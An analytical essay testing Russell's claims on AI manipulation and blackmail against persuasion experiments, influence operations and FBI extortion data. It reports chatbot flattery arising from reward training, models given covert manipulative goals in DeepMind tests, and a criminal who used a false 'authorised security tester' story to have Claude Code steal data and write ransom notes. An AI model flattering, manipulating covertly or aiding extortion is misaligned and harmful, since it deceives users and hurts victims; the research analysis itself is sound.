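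Severin Engelmann and colleagues (2019), in *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards*, analysed 194,829 behaviour records from Beijing's official credit website and 942 reports from the national one. The blacklists mostly described in detail what someone had done wrong and what the penalty was. The "redlists" of praiseworthy people gave much less detail about what had earned the praise. Russell's comparison with reinforcement learning therefore fits the system poorly, since citizens could learn what to avoid but not how to score well. His objection to a single standard of virtue also has less force against many separate lists, each with its own rules.

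The scheme appeared popular. In a 2018 online survey of 2,209 people in China, Genia Kostka (2019) found that 80% approved of social credit and about 1% disapproved. Fear of giving the wrong answer may explain some of this approval, and lack of information may explain more. In an experiment with Chinese students, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao (2022) found that support fell once the students learned the state could use the system for repression.

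## Manipulation by machines that learn what works

Unlike a government that scores its citizens, someone who manipulates people doesn't have to tell them what he wants. But he needs to know what influences them, and the records that automated surveillance collects are a good source of that information. Russell worries that software could use such records to change people's minds one at a time, and get better at it with practice. Large experiments since 2025 have tested parts of this worry.

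### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion changes someone's mind with reasons or information they can inspect, while coercion makes them comply by attaching a penalty to refusal. Both depend on the person's judgement. A shopkeeper who empties the till for a man with a gun, for example, has weighed up the options correctly. Manipulation bypasses or exploits that judgement.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. They accept that it can cost people money, but think it does deeper harm to autonomy, people's ability to act for their own reasons. Their definition depends on the influence being hidden. Shoppers can allow for a salesman's influence only if they know he is trying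 to sell them something.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider cases in which the designers of a system never meant it to manipulate anyone. They don't settle on one definition, but examine four properties that a definition might include:

- Incentive: influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. This separates a regular pattern from an accident, and makes no claim that the system has a mind.
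- Covertness: the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But a shopper who sees through a sales pitch and walks away has not been coerced. Covertness may also not be necessary, since a relative's guilt trip can work on people who recognize it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

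### An advert, a feed and a flatterer

Suppose a shop advertises running shoes to someone whose searches suggest that they have just taken up running. The advert is true, and the person knows it is an advert and can guess why it appeared. This is persuasion, even though software tailored it. But suppose the software has learned that this person buys things late at night when lonely, and holds the advert back until then. The advert is still true, but its timing is hidden and exploits a weakness, so it is manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people can manipulate with the truth, for instance by telling someone about recent plane crashes to stop them boarding a flight.

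A recommender system, the software that picks the next item in a social-media feed, is a harder case. Suppose it gradually shifts its users' political opinions because people with stronger opinions click more, though nobody at the company wanted this. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition by Susser and his co-authors under which manipulation must be intentional, so by that definition the feed manipulates no one. If manipulation is influence that bypasses judgement, the feed can manipulate people without anyone intending it. This wider meaning suits the study of AI risk better, because the effect on users is the same whether or not anyone intended it. Using it doesn't excuse the company, since Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do.

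Whether a feed has an incentive to change its users depends on how the company trains it. Carroll and colleagues use a test based on diagrams of cause and effect: a system has an incentive to change something if its actions can affect that thing and, through it, the reward. A feed therefore has an incentive to change someone's opinion now to get clicks next month only if its training counts later rewards, but any system trained on clicks may learn that angry headlines get them. Partly to reduce clickbait, some platforms have considered training for long-term results, which could allow slower and less visible manipulation.

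An incentive to manipulate people doesn't prove that a system does so. Platforms have had to lower the ranking of angry posts and clickbait by hand, as one would expect if their software had learned to promote them. But people also share angry posts without software's help, and outside researchers can seldom examine the systems. Harm is also difficult to establish, because the answer would depend on whether researchers compared the feed with posts in date order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all.

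A chatbot that flatters its users is closer to an established case. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers, software learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. Praising the user is one way to do that. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had begun to agree with users and praise them too much. The company said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. The incentive came from the training, and nobody at OpenAI had wanted the result. Users may know that chatbots flatter and still believe the compliment, so the influence is partly hidden. How much it harms them depends on whether they act on the praise, for instance by putting their savings into a bad business idea.

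### Tailor, observe, adjust

On page 105 of *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a system he fears, which tracks what someone reads, likes and probably knows, then writes a message to suit them that they are unlikely to disbelieve. It observes whether they open the message, how long they spend on it and whether they follow its links, and uses these signals to adjust the next one. Russell says the software behind social-media feeds has had its "insidious effect on political opinions" in this way.

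The argument rests on two premises that experiments can test. One is that tailoring a message to a person makes it more effective. The other is that feedback makes the system steadily better at influencing people.

The signals Russell mentions put some limits on the mechanism. If 3% of readers follow the link in one message and 4% follow the link in another, a system must show each message to about 5,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A large platform can do this in minutes. But a single person gives the system only a few signals a day, so it will learn what works on similar people long before it learns what works on that person. A click also doesn't show that a message changed someone's mind, since people follow some links because the headline annoyed them.

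### What tailoring adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested both premises in three experiments on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statement again. The researchers covered 707 issues and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement rose by 10 points, not that 10% of people changed sides.

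The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the person's initial rating and reasons for it. They trained others on past conversations paired with these details and nine more facts, such as age, gender and political party. They also built software to choose replies using all this information. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

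Instructions mattered more. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60, or 27% more. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

The best-known evidence for tailoring is a study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as showing that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But Salvi's team compared GPT-4 with personal details about its opponent to human debaters without them, so the figure combines the effects of the details and of debating a machine. GPT-4 without the details did not reliably beat the humans. This suggests that the details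 helped, but the study was much smaller than Hackenburg's.

Other results are just as mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. In both, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that large studies find little benefit from tailoring once the generic instructions are good.

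These studies show that a few facts about someone add little to a political argument, but they don't show that knowing people well is useless. In Hackenburg's experiments, even the untailored models could respond to whatever the person typed, which is a kind of tailoring. A swindler would also rather know that someone has just lost a husband or is behind with the rent than know their age, party and opinions, and no researcher could ethically test how well exploiting such facts works.

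### What feedback adds

The same experiments included a version of Russell's feedback loop that used real changes of opinion as the signal instead of clicks. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

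This added 2.32 points to the effect of Llama models, which anyone can download. A small Llama model went from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. Commercial models gained an average of 0.63 points. Training Llama models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations brought no reliable gain.

Feedback therefore helps, and it could let someone with little money build a persuasive chatbot that no AI company controls. But the researchers ran the loop only once, so their results can't show whether a system would keep improving. The small gain for commercial models might mean that feedback eventually stops helping or, as the researchers suggest, that these models produce such similar replies that choosing the better one makes little difference. Russell described machines that learn "quickly", and his argument depends on steady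 improvement, but the evidence supports only a useful one-off gain.

Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Software rated 81% of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model also lowered the accuracy of Llama models by about 2 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

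But models seem to persuade people by making more claims, whether true or false. When the researchers told a Llama model to make facts up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. Models that produce claims faster apparently make more mistakes.

### Debaters and canvassers

While those experiments compared machines with one another, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

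For the human side, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited 87 of the best to compete. Later they brought in 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

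| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their past conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their 1-point improvement could have been due to chance.

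The AI won mainly because it was fast. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, which fits the 2025 finding that the number of claims matters most. The result also means the AI showed no special insight into the people it talked to.

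In the last experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers from a fundraising company tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the company had raised more than £800,000. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with people who had chatted about something else. This is the best evidence that the effect extends beyond survey answers, though it's easier to give away part of a small bonus than your own savings.

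When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, most of the effect had faded. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI's effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

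### From persuasion to manipulation

The AI in these experiments mostly used persuasion. It argued openly for a position, and the other person could answer back or leave. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, but this probably made little difference, because *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages were no less persuasive when people were told an AI had written them.

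The line between persuasion and manipulation is less clear when the claims are false. In the 2026 experiments, how much people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They felt they learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Persuasion gives people reasons they can check, but nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. A system that changes minds this way partly bypasses people's judgement, even if nobody told it to deceive them.

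To test manipulation directly, researchers have to give the AI a goal that it conceals. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes nine such experiments with 10,101 people. Some participants talked with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques, others talked with a model that had only the goal, and a control group read information cards. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques separately from how far people's decisions changed, because a model could try many techniques that don't work. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives shifted people's beliefs, at least briefly, during ordinary conversations about advice. So covert influence by AI is possible in a laboratory, but there is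 much less evidence for it than for open persuasion.

Manipulators also struggle to get the attention that laboratory experiments provide. The people in Hackenburg's experiments were paid to read and reply for several minutes, and most voters wouldn't discuss housing policy with a stranger's chatbot for that long. A feed or a chatbot companion may argue badly, but people return to it every day, and neither set of experiments tested the effects of repeated contact.

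### Fabricated evidence and false crowds

Most real influence campaigns fabricate evidence or make an opinion look more common than it is, rather than relying on long conversations.

A deepfake is realistic video or audio of someone saying or doing something they never said or did, generated by software that has learned their face or voice from recordings. In *Human Compatible* (pp. 105–106) Russell imagines a phone video of a senator taking a bribe from a cocaine dealer, and expects such material to produce "unshakeable beliefs in things that never happened". In a cruder real case, a recorded phone call in January 2024 imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Deepfakes also help liars, since a politician caught on a genuine recording can now call it a fake. When a fabricated image is used as a threat, it works by coercion, because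 the victim knows it's false.

Some AI propaganda aims to persuade people without deceiving them, much as a cartoonist does. *Generative Propaganda*, which draws on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, to avoid legal trouble and protect their reputations. The paper argues that the word "deepfake" has led fact-checkers and officials to expect the wrong kind of misuse.

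Networks of false accounts, which Russell calls "bot armies", exploit the habit of judging an opinion by how many people seem to share it. Older networks often posted the same text from many accounts, which made them easy to find, but a language model can word every comment differently. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes an operation, named "Sneer Review" by OpenAI, in which Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game whose players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They then had it write a long article saying that the game had met with widespread backlash, and readers had no way of knowing that the operatives had created the backlash themselves.

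The best measurements of a real operation come from DCWeekly, a site that belonged to a Russian-backed network. Its operators began using AI partway through its life, and another paper called *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared its articles before and after. The study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site's output had doubled while the articles remained as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. This is good evidence that AI makes propaganda scalable, but it is little evidence of whether the site changed anyone's vote, which also depends on how many people read it.

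Disinformation campaigns still have difficulty finding readers. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that a campaign called Operation Overload emailed its own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, apparently because even a debunking would spread them. Wang's *Generative Propaganda Explained* cites Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which counted more than 500,000 AI-generated or manipulated posts linked to China in early 2025, but this total does not measure how many people read the posts or were influenced by them.

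### A right to mental security

In response, Russell proposes a right to mental security, or to a largely true information environment (p. 107). He argues that people expect to be safe from violence, and that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects this physical safety but not mental security. He writes that people are extremely vulnerable to false information because they tend to believe what they see and hear.

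Russell himself raises the main objection, which is that Article 19 of the Declaration protects the right to impart information through any media, so anyone in the world has the right to tell you something false. Democracies are reluctant to forbid this because a government can use the power to punish falsehood against its critics. Russell calls these fears justifiable, but he also thinks that freedom of thought requires access to true information, and that democracies have been naive to trust that the truth will win in the end (p. 108).

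His remedies (pp. 108–110) mostly avoid asking the state to decide what is true. He would like fact-checkers to have professional standards and licences, as notaries do. He wants lying to cost something, citing hotel sites that accept reviews only from people who have paid for a room. He also suggests penalties for creating fictitious recordings of real people. He is more wary of laws like Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which required platforms to remove illegal hate speech and fake news, and notes that critics called it unworkable and undemocratic.

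A right to a true information environment fits the problem only loosely. It wouldn't prevent an advert timed for when someone is lonely from manipulating them with true statements, and it would cover many false statements that are honest mistakes or open arguments that others can answer. A narrower right against hidden or fabricated influence would cover the advert, the false accounts and the deepfake, while leaving people free to be wrong in public. The EU's ban on manipulative AI takes roughly this approach, though it applies only where significant harm is likely.

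A narrower right would still not cover a chatbot that argues openly but makes many unreliable claims. The traditional reply to the free-speech worry is that other speakers will correct a falsehood, but nobody else hears a private conversation. Russell is reassured that almost no one wants to be lied to, which should give people a reason to adopt tools that help them tell truth from lies (pp. 109–110). Hackenburg's participants would need such tools, since they could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones unaided. The software that checked claims in those experiments agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, so similar software could in principle check a conversation as it happens. It would protect people only if they trusted its operator, who would then be well placed to mislead them.

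## Blackmail carried out with AI by criminals and states

Researchers can count extortion more easily than hidden influence, even though many victims are too ashamed to report it. A blackmailer has to tell his victim what he wants, which leaves complaints, ransom notes and court cases behind.

### Kinds of extortion

The main kinds of online extortion differ in what the criminal threatens to do:

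- In a ransomware attack, the threat is to keep the victim's files locked, and nothing secret need be involved.
- In data extortion, criminals copy the files and threaten to publish them. This is blackmail, usually of an organisation, although the people whose records would come out are often its patients, customers or staff.
- In sextortion, the threat is to publish sexual images of the victim, which may be real or fake. Criminals who target children often demand more images instead of money.

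Many gangs both lock files and threaten to publish them, so the statistics don't cleanly separate the two kinds of blackmail. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints sent to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists BianLian among the ten most reported kinds of ransomware, although by early 2024 the group had stopped locking files and was only stealing them.

The legal meaning of blackmail also varies. In English law, it covers any unwarranted demand made with menaces, including a threat of violence. The narrower kind, in which the threat is to reveal something, has long puzzled lawyers and philosophers.

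### Why selling silence is a crime

Suppose Ann learns that Bob, a married colleague, is having an affair. She may legally tell his wife or ask Bob for $5,000, but in most countries she commits a crime if she offers to keep quiet for $5,000. Yet Bob may usually offer her the same sum for her silence, and companies routinely buy silence through confidentiality agreements.

The American law professor James Lindgren proposed a solution in *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984), arguing that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to somebody else. Ann's threat works because Bob's wife has an interest in knowing, and Ann trades away that interest and keeps the money. A customer who threatens to sue a shop unless it refunds him is using his own claim, so he commits no crime. One difficulty is that Ann could lawfully sell the story to a newspaper, even though she would also be profiting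 from other people's interest in knowing.

Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman gave an economic answer in *Blackmail: An Economic Analysis of the Law* (1993). If blackmail were legal, people would spend time and money digging up secrets and then bury them again once the victim paid, which would produce nothing of value. This argument applies better to a private detective who searches for secrets than to Ann, who may have overheard a phone call.

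Lindgren's account mostly holds when software makes the threat. Bob's wife has the same interest in knowing his secret whether a person or a program writes the letter, and the money still goes to whoever runs the software. The account fits badly only when an AI agent blackmails someone without being told to, because there may be no person who gains. The economic account fits less well. Software that can read a million messages finds secrets with very little effort, so less effort is wasted on each threat while the harm to the victim stays the same. Defenders of the economic account could reply that people would spend more on protecting themselves as threats multiplied. That is plausible, but the main harm would then be the victims' fear, and the effort spent digging up secrets would matter little.

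In much of the blackmail that criminals carry out with AI, they have stolen or faked the leverage. Publishing stolen medical records or a fake sexual image is often a crime in itself, so threatening to do it is plainly wrong. It is harder to explain why blackmail is wrong when the software works from lawful sources, as did the agents that Lermen and colleagues used to identify the writers of pseudonymous posts. Naming the writer would usually be legal in the United States. Lindgren can still explain why charging for silence should be illegal, as long as someone else, such as an employer, has an interest in knowing who the writer is.

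### Which parts of the work software can do

A blackmailer needs leverage, a threat that frightens the victim and some way to settle the price. AI can help with each of these.

Finding leverage used to be the most laborious part of blackmail, because somebody had to read the letters or listen to the tapes. A language model can now search a large collection of stolen files for whatever would embarrass their owner.

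With AI, criminals can fabricate compromising images instead of having to find a real secret. The FBI warned in June 2023 that criminals were turning ordinary photographs from social media into sexual images and threatening to publish them. In February 2025 a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide after someone sent him an AI-generated nude image of himself and demanded $3,000, according to his parents. Such a threat works because the victim can't be sure that others will believe the image is fake. In December 2025 the FBI also warned that criminals were sending altered photographs as proof of kidnappings that never happened. This is extortion rather than blackmail because the threat is violence.

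Some blackmailers don't need a fake. For years spammers have emailed people claiming to hold embarrassing webcam footage that doesn't exist. Masarah Paquet-Clouston and colleagues (2019) traced bitcoin payments prompted by these emails and estimated that the spammers had made at least $1.3 million in eleven months.

A language model can easily write a blackmail threat, even in a language the criminal doesn't speak. It is harder for outsiders to judge how well a model negotiates. In 2025 the security company EclecticIQ reported that a ransomware gang called Global Group was advertising a chatbot that would bargain with victims. The gang was trying to recruit other criminals as partners, so the advertisement is poor evidence that the chatbot worked.

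Blackmail is AI-assisted when a person runs the scheme and software does some of these jobs. It is AI-run when software handles a case from choosing the victim to reaching a settlement, and the person does little more than set the goal and take the money. The system Russell describes in *Human Compatible* is clearly AI-run.

### Delilah

On page 105 of *Human Compatible*, Russell gives evidence that such systems existed. He writes that early in 2015 he suggested to a computer security expert, whom he doesn't name, that blackmail systems driven by reinforcement learning might soon be feasible, and that the expert laughed and said it was already happening. Russell adds that the first blackmail bot to be widely publicised was Delilah, identified in July 2016. A note on page 308 cites a blog post by Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research company Gartner.

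Delilah was malicious software that people picked up by downloading files from adult and gaming sites. Avivah Litan's *Have you met Delilah?* (2016) explained that it gathered information about the victim's family and workplace and could secretly film the victim through a webcam. The criminals used this material to pressure employees into helping them against their own employers. So they weren't mainly after the victim's money, which is the signal Russell's system would learn from.

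Litan also wrote that the software needed "a high level of human involvement" to pick out the people worth extorting. Criminals who lacked the skill to manipulate victims could hire others to do it. The software also froze infected computers, sometimes for more than ten seconds at a time, and its webcam function sometimes produced error messages.

The Register's *Extortion trojan watches until crims find you doing something dodgy* (2016) similarly reports that criminals needed strong social engineering skills, meaning the ability to manipulate people, to find targets they could extort or persuade. SC Media's *Delilah trojan seeks company weaknesses through insiders* relied on Litan's post. All three accounts originated with one Israeli security company, Diskin Advanced Technologies, and none names a victim.

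Delilah therefore automated the collection of material for blackmail, while people did the blackmailing. Nothing in these reports suggests that it used reinforcement learning or any other form of AI. Delilah doesn't support the claim that the system Russell describes was already in use.

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander disputed what the chapter says about deepfakes, biased algorithms, social media and job losses, but he didn't mention Delilah or blackmail. One of his arguments does apply to blackmail with fabricated material. He thought a fake sex tape would do a politician little harm, since anyone could already make a convincing fake photograph and "everyone will just laugh at you". That may be true of politicians, who have press officers and a public that expects dirty tricks, but a teenager whose classmates receive the picture has neither.

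### The Claude Code campaign

A much better example appeared nine years after Delilah. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming, to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Some coverage, such as that of The Japan Times (2025), left out the word "potentially".

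Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, and a few were higher. The criminal didn't lock any files, so this was data extortion, not ransomware.

Anthropic says the model made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. It studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that included their financial figures. It also drew up plans comparing ways to make money from each theft, such as extorting the organisation, selling the data and blackmailing individuals whose details were in the files.

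The criminal supplied the goal and a file of standing instructions, which contained his preferred methods, his priorities for choosing targets, and a cover story that he was an authorised security tester. The campaign was misuse in the ordinary sense, since a person intended the harm and deceived the system into helping.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. In the same interview, he said that one person could now do a team's work with the help of such systems. The second claim fits the published details better than the first. The table compares the two cases with the system Russell imagined.

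| Part of the work | Delilah, 2016 | Claude Code campaign, 2025 | Russell's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | People | Software searched; the criminal set priorities | Software |
| Finding leverage | Software collected; people sifted | Software | Software |
| Setting the demand | People | Software, from the victim's finances | Software |
| Writing the threat | Apparently people | Software | Software |
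| Negotiating | Apparently people | Not reported | Software |
| Learning from payments | No sign of it | Not reported | Software |

Claude did most of the work up to the ransom note. Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim replied or paid, so its account doesn't show whether the blackmail succeeded. The account also comes only from Anthropic, which sells Claude and could see what the criminal typed but not everything he did elsewhere. It is strong evidence that one person with an AI agent can attack many organisations at once, but weaker evidence about how much money such attacks bring in.

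### Money as a reward signal

Russell expects blackmail software to improve rapidly because money is "the perfect reward signal" for reinforcement learning. This is true only if money measures what the criminal wants, payments come often enough for the software to learn from, victims keep behaving in the same way, and the criminal can collect.

Most criminals want money, which they can measure directly, whereas a social-media company counts clicks because it can't measure what it cares about. But criminals don't always keep the money they receive. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide extorted 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, from Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company had shut the pipeline down, which left drivers queuing for petrol and drew the US government's attention. The government recovered most of the bitcoin within about a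 month, and DarkSide announced that it was closing. Software rewarded at the moment of payment would have counted the attack as a success despite these later losses.

The main weakness in the argument is that victims rarely pay. In 2020 an extortionist who had stolen the files of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, emailed its patients and demanded €200 in bitcoin from each to keep their therapy notes private. In April 2024 a Finnish court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki, who denied the charges and appealed, of 20,745 attempts at aggravated blackmail and 20 completed ones. By those figures, about one patient in a thousand paid. Some may have paid and told nobody, and some of the notes were already online, which gave patients less reason to pay. But the rate is still low, given that it is hard to think of more powerful leverage than someone's therapy notes.

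When only 0.1% of victims pay, blackmail software learns slowly which messages work. If a new wording doubled that share to 0.2%, the software would have to send each version to about 23,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Spammers can reach that many people, but they would have to repeat the test for each improvement, and most improvements are smaller and so take more messages to detect.

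Large organisations are more likely to pay, but there are far fewer of them. Detecting a rise in the share who pay from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 victims for each version tested. A criminal who attacked 17 organisations a month would need more than ten years to compare two versions.

Payments also arrive late, often after many messages, so it's hard to tell which message worked. Software could learn from something more frequent, such as whether the victim replies. But some people reply to stall while they call the police, so a reply doesn't always mean the criminal is closer to being paid. Clicks have the same weakness, which learning from payments was supposed to avoid.

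Victims also pay less often than they used to. Coveware, a company that negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and only 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Among those who faced only a threat to publish stolen data, 19% paid. One reason is that paying doesn't reliably stop criminals from keeping the data or using it again. When British police took over the servers of the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid. The American education software company PowerSchool paid an extortionist after a theft in December 2024, and five months later someone used the same data to extort individual school districts.

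Blackmail software rewarded only for the money it collects would probably learn to return to victims who have already paid, because they are more likely to pay again. As word spread, other victims would have less reason to pay, and this tactic would stop working.

Collecting the money is another obstacle for blackmailers. Investigators can trace bitcoin, and exchanges can freeze it. Children tend to pay in other ways, often with prepaid or gift cards, which someone then has to turn into cash. According to the FBI, these cards were the most common form of payment among complainants aged 17 or younger, at 31%, across all kinds of online crime.

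The money blackmail brings in is a good measure of success, but training software on it is slow. Hackenburg and colleagues trained persuasive chatbots on tens of thousands of conversations with measured results, and few extortionists will ever have that much data. Blackmail software has improved mainly because AI companies trained general-purpose models to write, program and search, for reasons unrelated to crime.

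### Which victims become worth pursuing

Blackmail software doesn't have to learn anything to change who is at risk, because it can do so just by being cheap. The expected profit from a blackmail scheme is

N × (p × A − c),

where N is the number of targets, p the share who pay, A the amount each payer hands over, and c the cost of pursuing one target. A target is worth pursuing when p × A is greater than c, or in other words when the person could pay more than c ÷ p.

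Suppose a member of a human gang spends two hours on each target, at $10 an hour, and 1% of targets pay. Software costs 50 cents per target but is much less convincing, so only 0.2% pay. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works. For 10,000 people who could each pay $500, they give:

| | Human gang | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $20 | $0.50 |
| Share who pay | 1% | 0.2% |
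| Expected income per target | $5 | $1 |
| Profit on 10,000 targets | −$150,000 | $5,000 |
| Smallest payment worth pursuing | $2,000 | $250 |

The software is a fifth as likely as the gang to get a victim to pay, yet it makes a profit where the gang would lose a lot of money. Anyone who could pay between $250 and $2,000 becomes worth blackmailing, including a large share of adults in rich countries.

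Automation makes less difference in attacks on rich targets. Suppose a gang pays people $10,000 to attack a company that could pay $200,000, and they have a 20% chance of success. The gang's expected profit is $30,000. Software that costs $1,000 and succeeds 10% of the time would have an expected profit of $19,000, so the gang does better with people. It would do better still with skilled people who use software to save time, much as the criminal in Anthropic's report did.

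Fraudsters lose most of their time on people who reply but never pay. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, argues that they write absurd emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible answer. Software can keep talking to doubters for almost nothing, so fraudsters who use it have less reason to put them off. A blackmailer can likewise use it to argue for weeks with someone who will probably never pay.

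If the share of victims who pay falls to the 0.1% of the Finnish case, however, the software in the table only breaks even. Gathering leverage also adds to the cost. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each attempt to identify a pseudonymous writer. At $2 per target, the smallest payment worth pursuing rises from $250 to $1,000, even before the software has found anything to hold against the person. On these assumptions, mass blackmail is profitable mainly when the leverage costs almost nothing because the criminal has faked it or stolen it in bulk.

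Human labour can also be very cheap. The FBI reports that organised criminals in Southeast Asia use victims of human trafficking as forced labour to run investment scams. If labour cost $1 an hour, the gang in the example could profitably pursue anyone able to pay $200, a lower minimum than with the software. Criminals who already use forced labour gain little by replacing it with software.

The calculation also leaves out the risk of being caught and imprisoned. Thousands of threats create thousands of witnesses, and the company whose model the criminal uses may notice and close the account, as Anthropic did.

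### What the complaints show

Extortion was the second most common complaint to the FBI's centre in 2025, after phishing, with 89,129 complaints and losses of $122.5 million. The centre also received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, but these overlap with other categories, so the two figures can't be added. Ransomware accounted for 3,611 complaints and $32.3 million in losses. The FBI says this loss figure is artificially low because it leaves out lost business and some victims don't report an amount.

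Where victims of sextortion gave their age, the losses look like this:

| Age | Submissions | Reported losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

The averages include people who paid nothing. Young people report the crime most often and lose the least money, but money is a poor measure of the harm to a child being forced to produce more images.

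Few extortion complaints to the FBI mention AI. The FBI began counting complaints that refer to AI in 2025. That year they included 1,764 extortion complaints, about 2% of all extortion complaints, with losses of $2.9 million. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, with no reported losses. Across all types of complaint, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses, and extortion for about a third of one percent.

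The label depends on what victims notice. Someone who receives a fluent threat can't tell whether a model wrote it, and a company may never learn that an AI agent searched its files. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams also don't realise that AI was involved. The true share could therefore be well above 2%, although the label can also overcount, since it includes complaints that merely mention AI.

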